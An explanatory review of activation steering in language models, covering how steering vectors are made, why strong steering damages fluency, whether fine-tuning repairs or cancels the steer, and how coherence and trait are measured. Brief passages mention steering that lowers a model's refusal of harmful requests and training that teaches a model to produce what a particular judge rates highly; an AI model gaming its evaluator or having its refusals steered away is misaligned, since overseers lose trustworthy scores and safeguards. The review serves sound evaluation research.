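# Can fine-tuning repair the fluency damage of activation steering without undoing the steer?

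## Activation steering, its damage to fluency, and two ways training could repair it

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes internally as it writes. It usually adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) at one or more points in the computation. Researchers have used it to shift behaviours such as honesty, sentiment, style and the tendency to refuse harmful requests. It needs little data and does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

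Strong steering makes the text worse, and if it is strong enough, the model repeats itself or produces nonsense. An obvious remedy is to train the model a little more, until it writes fluently again. But fluency can return for two reasons. The model may have learned to write well while still showing the steered behaviour, or it may have learned to offset the vector, which restores fluency by cancelling the steer.

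### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the process. The model looks up a vector for each input token. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. The model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

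Each layer adds its output to the vector it received and passes the sum on. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map to it and "writes" to the stream by adding its output.

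Anything added to the residual stream stays there for every later layer unless one of them removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that parts of trained networks do this by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. A steering vector is also added to the stream, so a later layer could in principle learn to subtract it.

### How a steering vector is made and applied

Steering works to the extent that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the values in the stream. Braun thinks it is almost certainly false that all features are linear directions, but some come close enough for steering to be useful.

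The standard recipe for finding the direction is a difference of means. To get a vector for brevity, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, ran models on prompts asking for a very brief summary and on prompts that elicit long answers. They recorded the activation h at the last token of the user's turn, averaged within each group and subtracted:

v = (mean of h with the trait) − (mean of h without the trait)

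Whatever the two groups share cancels out, so v contains all the differences between them, including unwanted ones. Directions for different features can also overlap. Braun cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Details of the method vary. For example, *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens of an answer.

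Applying the vector takes one line:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength, and a negative α suppresses the trait. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, add the vector at one layer near the middle of the model. Others add vectors at many layers. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) added them at every token in layers 2 to 22 of a Llama 2 chat model.

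A strength of 2 means little by itself, because activations are larger in some models than in others. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore set the strength relative to the average activation length in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They observe that the steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer.

### Writing the steer into the weights

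If researchers steer a model by adding a vector while it runs, they can undo the steering by no longer adding the vector. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists this reversibility among the main differences between steering and training, which changes the model's weights. The alternative is embedded steering, where researchers edit the weights once and don't need to add a vector afterwards.

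Some steers fit into the weights easily. A layer writes to the stream by multiplying an internal vector z by a matrix W, so its contribution is Wz. Suppose the aim is to remove a behaviour with direction d, where d has length one. The number dᵀh gives the amount of d in the activation, and this operation, projection, takes it out:

h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

Now apply the same operation to what the layer writes, and regroup:

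Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The bracket on the right is a matrix, and replacing W with it stops the layer from writing anything along d. Glass and colleagues do this for the matrices that write to the stream. Replacing W with W + a·ddᵀW instead multiplies the output's component along d by 1 + a.

By contrast, folding the constant offset in h + αv into a matrix would require some W′ with W′z = Wz + αv for every z. No such matrix exists, because when z is zero, the left side is zero and the right side is αv. Glass and colleagues therefore conclude that ordinary additive steering cannot be folded into the weights.

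Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, seem to hold the opposite, since they treat a steering vector as a kind of weight update. The two accounts are compatible because some layers add a constant vector b, called a bias, after the multiplication, giving Wz + b, and replacing b with b + αv embeds the offset. Many models, including the Llama family, normally have no bias at that point, so someone would have to add one. Elhage and colleagues mention a way to do without biases, but it needs a coordinate of the stream that always equals one. According to *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a trained bias also usually acts before the layer's output joins the stream, while a steering vector acts after it, which changes how training signals flow through each.

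The difference between scaling and adding matters because scaling can only strengthen a component that is already present. With d = (0, 1) and a = 4, scaling turns the activation (2, 1) into (2, 5) but leaves (2, 0) unchanged, whereas adding (0, 4) turns (2, 0) into (2, 4). Results on embedded projection or scaling therefore may not apply to added vectors.

### Why strong steering spoils the text

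The later layers were trained on activations that the earlier layers produced in the normal way. A strong steer changes these activations, and Stickland and colleagues find the resulting loss of quality unsurprising because the model did not encounter such states in training. Adding a vector changes the activation's direction and, as Chen and colleagues point out, also increases its length. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes the downstream symptoms of this drift as repetition and higher perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

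Xu and colleagues put this idea in geometric terms. They assume that natural activations cluster in a limited region, that the remaining layers can reliably decode activations in that region, and that a large enough step in almost any fixed direction leaves it. Curves derived from this assumption fit their measurements, which is suggestive evidence but not a direct test.

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images, on one billion activations so that it could move unnatural activations back towards natural ones. Applying this correction after steering made the text more fluent at the same level of steering effect. Unnatural activations must therefore cause at least some of the damage, and at least some of it can be repaired without losing the trait. Much of the damage remained, though. In one test, on a vector for an "evil" persona, the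 corrected model at strength 3 scored 34 out of 100 for fluency, the same as the uncorrected model at strength 2.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and KL divergence

The other approach is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights instead of correcting its activations as it runs. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of texts. A loss function scores how far the model's output is from the desired output, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower that score.

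Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a very common variant that needs less compute and memory. It keeps each original matrix W fixed and adds a trainable product BA to it, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A LoRA addition can act much like a steering vector. At rank 1, it adds a fixed direction b to the layer's output, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes this as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. Sometimes even the dependence on the input mostly disappears. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA additions on a single layer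 of Gemma 3 12B and examined the vectors they added on training examples and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The vectors nearly always lay along a single line. This shows that training readily finds solutions that amount to adding a constant vector, though each task involved one general concept, such as a taste for risk, so the result may not hold for all fine-tuning.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. A small shift in the activations entering a layer's feed-forward part alters the output through nearly the same terms as a small change to that part's weights, though the weight change has one extra term, from the final matrix. If training can imitate a steering vector, it can presumably imitate the vector's negative too.

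KL divergence, the last piece of equipment, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two next-token distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

with the sum running over all tokens x. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. If P gives two tokens 50% each and Q gives them 90% and 10%, then D(P‖Q) is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two gives about 0.37, so the order matters. As a training loss, KL divergence pulls one model's predictions towards another's, and the other model can be the same one without the steer.

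### A toy example

To illustrate the problem, suppose a model's residual stream holds just two numbers, with activation h = (2, 1). The later layers compute fluency as h₁ − 0.5·h₂ and the trait as h₂. Without steering, fluency is 1.5 and the trait is 1.

Adding the steering vector (0, 4) changes the activation to (2, 5). The trait rises to 5, but fluency drops to −0.5 because the fluency readout happens to depend on the coordinate that the steer increases. Training could bring fluency back to 1.5 in two ways.

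Repair A adds 2 to the fluency readout. The activation stays at (2, 5), so fluency is 1.5 and the trait is still 5.

Repair B, cancellation, has a trained layer write (0, −4) into the stream. This returns the activation to (2, 1), which restores fluency to 1.5 but also returns the trait to 1.

The table gives the squared error under two losses. One measures only how far fluency is from 1.5, and the other also measures how far the trait is from its unsteered value.

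| State | Activation | Fluency | Trait | Loss on fluency alone | Loss on whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered | (2, 5) | −0.5 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Repair A | (2, 5) | 1.5 | 5 | 0 | 16 |
| Repair B | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On fluency alone, both repairs score zero. If the score measures how well they match the whole unsteered output, B does far better, because the steered trait then counts as an error. Stickland and colleagues train steered models to match unsteered ones, and they acknowledge that in theory this training weakens steering on any behaviour.

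When A and B tie, training can settle on a mixture of the two. Suppose it can adjust two parameters, a constant c in the fluency readout and an amount w that the layer writes along the second coordinate. Both start at zero and have the same learning rate. Fluency is then 2 − 0.5(5 + w) + c. Raising c by one raises fluency by one, while lowering w by one raises it by only a half, so gradient descent moves c twice as far as w. It stops at c = 1.6 and w = −0.8, where fluency is 1.5 and the trait is 4.2. A fifth of the steer is gone, even though the loss did not include the trait. With the whole-output loss, the same two parameters end at c = 0 and w = −4, which is Repair B.

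The outcome can therefore lie anywhere between the two repairs, depending on the loss and on which weights are trainable. If only the fluency readout were trainable, even the whole-output loss would end at Repair A, because training couldn't change the trait. In real models, however, fluency and the trait are both expressed through the same next-token probabilities, and nobody can write down a loss that captures only fluency.

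### What distinguishes the experiments

Published experiments differ in whether the vector is on during training, whether it is on at test, and where the training text comes from.

When the steering vector is on during training, the loss reflects the damage it does to fluency, and the weights can adapt by either repairing that damage or cancelling the steer. If the vector is off, there is no such damage during training, so any weight changes that help or hurt when the vector is later turned on are accidental.

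The effect of either repair depends on whether the vector is on at test. If the vector is removed from the toy model after training, Repair A leaves the activation at (2, 1) and the trait at 1, its ordinary value. Under Repair B the layer still writes (0, −4), so the activation is (2, −3) and the trait falls to −3. Fluency overshoots to 3.5 in both cases. Training that cancels the steer can therefore leave a model that leans the other way once the vector is removed. Some researchers use this effect deliberately. In "preventative steering" they add the vector for an unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards, to keep the model from acquiring the trait. Whether the vector is on at test matters for other uses too. Chen and colleagues trained with a vector on to improve accuracy at mathematics and other tasks, and adding the vector again at test removed the gain.

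The source of the training text matters because ordinary fine-tuning moves a model towards the distribution that text came from. The usual next-token loss equals, on average, the KL divergence from that distribution to the model's own, plus a constant. If the vector is on during training and the text was sampled from the unsteered model, the loss is therefore lowest when the model cancels the steer completely. Text sampled from the steered model contains the trait, along with any faults the steer caused. If the vector is also on during training, the model already matches this text's distribution, so training on it corrects nothing unless someone filters out the bad samples first. Text from elsewhere, such as a public instruction dataset, can strengthen or weaken the trait, depending on how much of the trait it contains.

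Studies vary widely in when they apply the steer. The post *follow up experiments on preventative steering* compares several kinds of training text, with the vector on in training and off at test. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on text that a steered copy generated, and never add the vector to the model they train. Glass and colleagues use an embedded steer, which can't be switched off and so is present throughout training and testing.

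| Work | Vector in training | Vector at test | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickland and colleagues | On, except in some batches | On | Ordinary, mostly harmless requests |
| Chen and colleagues, supervised runs | On | Off | Existing datasets or a teacher model |
| *follow up experiments on preventative steering* | On | Off | Trait-eliciting data, ordinary data or the model's own output |
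| Blank and colleagues | Off | Off | Output of a steered copy of the model |
| Glass and colleagues | In the weights | In the weights | Instruction data, or the model's own answers scored by a reward model |

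## Measuring coherence separately from the steered trait

The toy model gave fluency and the trait as two numbers, but in a real model researchers have to estimate both from the text it writes. They have to keep the estimates separate enough that losing the trait doesn't look like gaining fluency, or they will mistake cancelling the steer for repairing the damage it did.

### Judges with two scales

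Researchers usually have a second language model, the judge, score each reply. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt telling it to be deceptive or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. One judge scored the replies from 0 to 100 under two sets of instructions, one for the trait and one for coherence, which covered fluency, structure, grammar and relevance. When scoring honesty, the judge also received a record of what the model should have disclosed, so leaving something out counted as dishonest.

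With separate scales for coherence and the trait, researchers can look for the strongest steer that keeps the text acceptable. Herbster and colleagues aimed to keep coherence at or above 90% of the level the model reaches when a prompt asks for the trait. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles and required an average coherence of 75, stricter than the usual 50, to keep out repetitive text. A vector that ruins one reply in five could still pass, because they tried each setting on five questions in the first round of tuning, and four replies at 95 plus one at 0 average 76.

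The trait itself can also affect the coherence score. In Herbster and colleagues' study, unsteered replies scored 94 for coherence when prompted to be compassionate and 88 when prompted to be dismissive. The effect is probably larger for some of the styles that Subbiah and colleagues tested, which include stream of consciousness, onomatopoeia and archaic language. A judge that grades structure and grammar may mark down a good imitation of any of them, and training that removed the style would then seem to improve coherence. Coherence is therefore better measured against text prompted to show the trait, as in the 90% rule, than against ordinary unsteered text.

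### Three scores and their harmonic mean

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, splits the judgement into three. For each reply, the judge gives 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (is it there?), for the instruction (does the reply address the request?) and for fluency. The instruction score catches a model that writes good prose about the wrong subject. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

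O = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is zero, O is zero. An unreadable reply full of the concept therefore scores zero, as does a fluent reply that lacks the concept. The benchmark uses half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to compute the reported score, so a strength that happens to suit only the first half does not inflate the result.

The harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores works well for ranking steering methods but poorly for judging a repair, because it treats the three scores alike. Suppose a steered reply scores 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 1.2 overall. If training then changes the scores to 1, 2 and 2, the overall score rises to 1.5 even though training has cancelled half of the steer.

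The scores can move far apart as steering strength changes. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered a fine-tuned version of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with difference-of-means vectors for 100 concepts. They scored the outputs on AxBench's three scales at 12 strengths, set relative to the largest activation along each concept's direction in the training examples. "Quality" below is the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency scores.

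| Strength | Concept (0–2) | Quality (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 0.03 |

Between strengths 0.2 and 0.4, the concept score rose from 0.50 to 0.82, but quality fell from 1.01 to 0.25. The concept score alone would make this look like a clear success. At strength 4 the concept score was even higher, but Castillo and colleagues note that the judge detected the concept in output that was no longer coherent language. For example, a string of words about databases can count as expressing the concept of databases even if it makes no sense.

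On another model, SmolLM3 3B, however, the concept score rose to 0.92 and then fell to 0.27, about its unsteered level, as the text became incoherent. A low trait score under a strong steer can therefore mean either that the model has lost the trait or that the text is too broken to show it. In the second case, a real repair would raise both the trait and coherence scores.

For later tests, the researchers picked the strength with the best harmonic mean of concept and fluency, which for Pythia was 0.2. Even at that strength, only 6 of the 50 concepts they examined scored at least 1 on concept and at least 0.5 on fluency. Counting the cases that pass both thresholds is more informative than averaging each score separately. If half of the replies show the trait in gibberish and the other half are fluent without it, both averages are 1, the same as if every reply scored a middling 1 on both.

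### Checking the judge against people

Castillo and colleagues also had three people rate 150 replies without seeing the judge's scores. The judge matched the human rating exactly on 60% of the replies for the concept, 53% for the instruction and 42% for fluency. Pairs of raters matched each other on 54%, 35% and 59%, respectively. So the judge did about as well as a second person on the concept, better on the instruction and clearly worse on fluency, which is the score that matters most for a repair.

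The judge gave 126 of the 150 replies the middle fluency mark, a 1. These included 73 of the 88 replies that people gave the top mark and 10 of the 15 that people gave a 0. Training could therefore turn text that people find unreadable into text they find faultless while the judge's score stays at 1.

However, human ratings rose with the judge's fluency scores, averaging 0.44, 1.50 and 2.00 for replies it scored 0, 1 and 2. Averaged over many replies, such a judge's scores can probably show which of two models is more fluent, but not how much of the lost fluency has come back. A 0 to 100 scale allows finer distinctions, but only comparison with human ratings can show whether the judge makes them reliably. The judges that Subbiah and colleagues used came from earlier work on "persona vectors", whose researchers had compared the trait judge with people on evil, sycophancy and hallucination.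 Agreement on those traits is little evidence that the judge is reliable on rhyme or screenplay format.

### Perplexity

Perplexity needs no judge, only the probability that some language model gave to each of the text's T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token | everything before it))

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity under the unsteered model, the obvious choice, reflects both fluency and the steered trait. Steering is meant to produce text that the unsteered model would seldom write, so a successful steer raises perplexity even when every sentence is fluent. Repetition can lower perplexity, because language models readily continue a pattern that has already appeared.

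This example uses invented probabilities for three 50-token replies to a question about the weather, where the steered trait is pirate slang. In the fluent pirate reply, the unsteered model assigns low probability to ten slang tokens. The third reply repeats "rain, rain, rain" to the end, and the model assigns low probability to only its first two tokens.

| Reply | Token probabilities | Perplexity, unsteered model | Perplexity, same model asked for pirate slang |
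|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and fluent | 50 at 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Pirate and fluent | 40 at 0.5, 10 at 0.001 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Loop | 2 at 0.01, 48 at 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The loop gets the best perplexity score and the good pirate reply gets the worst. Training that cancelled the steer would lower perplexity from 6.9 to 2.0 and look like a complete repair.

The last column shows a partial remedy from Herbster and colleagues. They gave the unsteered model a system prompt asking for the trait, then used it to measure the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) of the steered text. In the example, the prompt raises the probability of the slang tokens to 0.2 and lowers ten of the plain reply's tokens to 0.1, so the pirate reply now scores better than the plain one, but the loop still scores better than both. Herbster and colleagues also measured only the first 50 tokens, to make replies of different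 lengths comparable, which would miss any loop that starts later.

### Repetition counts and capability tests

Counting repeated phrases directly catches loops, which get good perplexity scores. The usual unit is the 4-gram, a run of four tokens. "The cat sat on the cat sat on the cat sat on" contains nine 4-grams if each word is a token, but only four different ones. Herbster and colleagues measured the share of repeated 4-grams within each reply in ten-turn conversations between the steered model and a simulated user in distress. With a fixed vector added at every token, the share rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. The share stayed stable under a method that changes only the tokens whose activations fall on the dismissive side of a boundary. The team also counted 4-grams and near-identical sentences carried over from earlier turns. Those counts rise in any long conversation,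 so they are meaningful only when compared with counts from an unsteered one.

The repetition count within a reply also tends to rise with length, since longer texts have more chances to repeat. In the compassion tests, strong steering with the fixed vector lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, so a fair comparison needs passages of equal length. A repetition count also misses nonsense that doesn't repeat.

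Capability tests measure whether the model can still do other tasks. MMLU uses multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MT-Bench uses open-ended questions whose answers a judge grades. An MMLU answer needs only one letter, so a model whose longer replies start looping after a hundred tokens could still score well. MT-Bench requires connected text, but its grades mix coherence with knowledge and helpfulness. The steered trait itself can also lower the grades, since compassion, for example, does not help answer a question about a spreadsheet formula.

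Steering can also reduce capability while leaving coherence fairly high. At the strengths that Herbster and colleagues selected, coherence was 87 to 89 with the fixed vector, compared with 94 to 95 for the model prompted to show the trait. But the vector lowered scores on MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's. A repaired model could likewise write well but have lost other abilities, so capability tests are useful alongside a coherence score but can't replace it.

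### Evaluation suites from 2026

Three suites published in 2026 widen these measurements in different ways. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval in March. This suite varies how specific the target is, covering personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail each. For enthusiasm, the broad target is high enthusiasm, the middle one is celebratory emphasis and the narrow one is the word "hooray". A judge scores concept, instruction and fluency from 0 to 4, and the suite combines the scores in a harmonic mean, as AxBench does.

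On Gemma 2 9B, difference-of-means vectors averaged 2.76 on the broad targets and 0.07 on the narrow ones, while prompting stayed around 3 at every level. A program can check for a narrow target such as the word "hooray" without a judge, but simple steering vectors barely produce such targets, and Xu and colleagues found that the concept score often stayed low even when stronger steering degraded the text. Tests of a repair will therefore mostly have to use broad traits, which need a judge. For redundancy, one of SteerEval's broad traits, counting repetition could misclassify successful steering as damage.

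*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) sets one strength for each method using separate data, then tests at that strength whether the steer works, whether general ability survives, and whether the steer still works when the prompt changes, for example through a role-play framing or a translation. It covers four methods and eight behaviours, using six models in all. On Llama 2 7B Chat, contrastive activation addition, a difference-of-means method, raised accuracy on hallucination questions from 58% to 84%. Under a role-play framing, a related control score fell from 0.78 to 0.67. All the tasks are multiple choice, so the suite doesn't measure the quality of written text, and a method could pass all three tests even if the steered model writes gibberish.

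Yang, Jiang and colleagues released SteerScope, the broadest of the three, in October (*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, 2026). Its 15 metrics include fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For methods with an adjustable strength, they plotted the trait against an average of eleven side effects as the strength increased, instead of comparing methods at a single setting. No activation steering method expressed the trait more strongly than prompting on either model without causing larger side effects. For example, a method that learns how strongly to steer each token raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2 on the larger model, but lowered side-effect scores, rescaled to a common range, by an average of 0.12.

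In the same study, some weak steers improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains. A change in an unrelated score may therefore come from the vector's content rather than from general damage, and a repair that removes the change might also remove part of the steer.

The second finding is that steering often does more damage on unfamiliar prompts. Yang and colleagues took vectors built and tuned on English and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Difference-of-means vectors on the smaller model raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the others. Of the 13 methods compared, 9 lost more fluency in the other languages and 11 lost more on the instruction score. Recovery training on English text could conceivably repair only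 the English damage, and an English test would then show a complete repair.

### A fair test of a repair

If a steered model's text reads better after fine-tuning, the first step is to sweep the steering strength again, because training may simply have weakened the vector's effect. The invented figures below give trait and coherence scores, each out of 100, for a model before training and for two possible outcomes after it.

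| Strength | Before training | After partial cancellation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 85 | 30 / 92 | 50 / 92 |
| 2 | 80 / 50 | 50 / 85 | 80 / 85 |
| 4 | 90 / 10 | 80 / 50 | 90 / 60 |

At strength 2, coherence rises from 50 to 85 after either repair or partial cancellation. But partial cancellation only halves the vector's effect, so using strength 1 without training would give the same result. Comparing coherence at equal trait expression distinguishes the two. At a trait score of 80, coherence is 85 after repair but still 50 after partial cancellation. The same comparison works if training subtracts a fixed amount of the vector instead of halving it.

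The comparison at equal strength is still worth reporting, because the drop in the trait from 80 to 50 shows how much of the steer the training has offset. The strengths tested also need to be close together. On Pythia, most of the collapse in quality happened between two neighbouring settings, so a coarser sweep could easily match the wrong points.

The next step is to measure the trait with the vector off. If training has cancelled the steer, the trait should now fall below its ordinary level, as it did in the toy example. A judge's scale may hide this drop, because a model that already scores 0 for evil without steering can't score any lower. It helps to choose a trait that the unsteered model shows in moderation, such as formality, or to ask for the trait in a prompt and see whether the model shows it less after training. If the trait is instead unusually strong with the vector off, the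 training has probably taught it to the model directly, perhaps because the training text contained it. Fluent text that shows the trait with the vector on would then be weak evidence that the model had learned to write well under the steer.

The test also needs a control, a copy of the original model fine-tuned in the same way on the same text but without the vector. Running the control with the vector off shows how much the training improves the model's writing in general. The unsteered Pythia model scored only 1.44 out of 2 for quality, so ordinary fine-tuning could improve its writing even without steering. Running the control with the vector on shows whether having the vector present during training made a difference. If the control then writes as well as the model trained with the vector, at the same level of the trait, the extra training explains the improvement and the model did not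 need to adapt to the vector.

Finally, people should rate a sample of replies from each condition without knowing which condition each reply came from. The judge may make different errors on broken text than on repaired text, so checking its scores on one kind doesn't show that they are reliable on the other. If a judge selected the training text or supplied the reward, a different judge should score the result, because training may teach the model to produce what that particular judge rates highly. A second test with the same judge is a weaker safeguard. Herbster and colleagues had their judge compare replies in pairs as well as score them one at a time, which guards against an odd use of the scale but not against a preference that affects both tasks.

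## How fluency falls as steering gets stronger

Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it beats the trait and coherence scores that a steered model can reach without it, and those scores depend heavily on steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) predicts the effects of increasing the strength using a model simple enough to solve on paper, then tests those predictions on eleven real models.

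### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified model, every token and every context (the text so far) belongs to one concept. A token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other concept. Each context has its own vector h, which training can set to any value, and a single matrix turns h directly into a score for every token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.

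The steering vector is the usual difference of means, between contexts with the target concept and contexts without it. Adding it at strength α raises the score of each token z by αM(z), where

M(z) = (mean log-probability of z after contexts with the concept) − (mean log-probability of z after contexts without it)

The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling them to add up to one. Steering therefore changes the probability of z from p(z) to

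p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The table shows an invented example with four tokens and a steer towards joy. The last column gives the rise in cross-entropy, which measures how much worse the steered model predicts ordinary text.

| Strength | "happy" (M = 1) | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "the" (M = 0) | "gloomy" (M = −1) | Both joy tokens | Rise in cross-entropy |
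|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 11% | 7% | 75% | 7% | 18% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 18% | 34% | 46% | 2% | 52% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 14% | 72% | 13% | 0% | 86% | 2.14 |
| 4 | 7% | 91% | 2% | 0% | 98% | 4.05 |

As steering gets stronger, a token's probability rises while its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions, and falls once the average exceeds it. The probability of "happy" therefore rises until a strength of about 2.2, then falls as "ecstatic" replaces it. Only the token with the highest M keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this "bump", and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The useful range lies between those peaks, where the model favours the concept but still spreads probability over several words. At higher strengths, one or a few tokens take nearly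 all the probability at every step, which would explain why strongly steered models repeat themselves.

The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, as in the column for both joy tokens. Cross-entropy behaves differently. For small α it rises by about

½ × (variance of M) × α²

where the variance is taken over the model's normal predictions and averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum of its error, where a tiny step in any direction costs almost nothing. Weak steering is therefore cheap, and at first each doubling of the strength quadruples the cost. The formula holds only near zero. In the example it gives 0.13 at strength 1, close to the true 0.15, but 2.1 at strength 4, about half the true figure.

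In real transformers, the error levels off at very high steering strengths. The model normalises the residual stream before turning it into token scores, which removes the stream's length and keeps its direction. At these strengths the steering vector is much larger than everything else in the stream, so it sets that direction and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades performance. This is true of cross-entropy on ordinary text, but the theorem does not show that every steer makes text less readable. Part of the 0.15 increase in cross-entropy at strength 1 is the steer's intended effect.

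### How well real models match

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and the steers covered twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text matched the theory best. It was lowest near zero strength and levelled off at the extremes. Steering middle or late layers also produced the predicted bumps in next-token probabilities. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words under the "evil" vector included "murderous" and "terror".

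The S-shaped curve for the concept appeared less reliably, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues call it "partially verified". Curves for lying were messier than those for joy, and steering early layers gave erratic results. On Gemma 3 1B, the "evil" curve rose, dipped and rose again, partly because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of the early rise. In other cases, the most likely token at some steering strengths was a punctuation mark unrelated to the concept.

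Some mismatch is expected, because the simplified model has no layers after the steer, whereas in a transformer the added vector affects every later layer. At high strength, the tokens with the highest M dominated when the team steered the last layer, but often did not when they steered a middle one.

### Sweeps on fifty behaviours and on larger models

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from capital letters and pirate talk to narcissism and impressions of Marie Curie. They added difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 with multipliers from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies out of 100 for trait expression and coherence. As the multiplier increased, trait expression rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence fell throughout, almost to zero at the highest strengths.

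Mean coherence was 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. Mean relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, so they probably include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice. They show how badly steering can perform when its strength isn't tuned and don't measure its best performance.

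Different scoring methods may explain why Bas and Novak found that trait expression fell at high strengths, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues found an S-shaped curve. Bas and Novak's judge graded how well each reply showed the behaviour, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to count any word linked to the concept, even in nonsense.

Herbster and colleagues tuned their steers much more carefully, testing several strengths at every layer of Llama 3.3 70B and of Qwen3.6 27B, a smaller model from another family. They picked the setting with the most trait expression among those that met their coherence threshold. The table gives trait expression and coherence for a fixed vector added at every token.

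| Model and trait | Layer | Strength | Bad prompt, no steer | Bad prompt, steered | Good prompt, no steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 26 of 80 | 4 | 24 / 94 | 75 / 89 | 93 / 95 |
| Llama, compassion | 29 of 80 | 2 | 25 / 88 | 78 / 87 | 81 / 94 |
| Qwen, honesty | 32 of 64 | 5 | 31 / 94 | 80 / 93 | 94 / 95 |
| Qwen, compassion | 32 of 64 | 3 | 20 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 83 / 95 |

The selection rule is designed to keep coherence high, so the drawback of steering is mostly that the model expresses the trait too weakly. Llama's honesty score, for example, reached only 75, 18 points below what a good prompt achieves. The model broke down when steering went beyond the chosen settings. Strong compassion steering pushed Llama's accuracy on MMLU below 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

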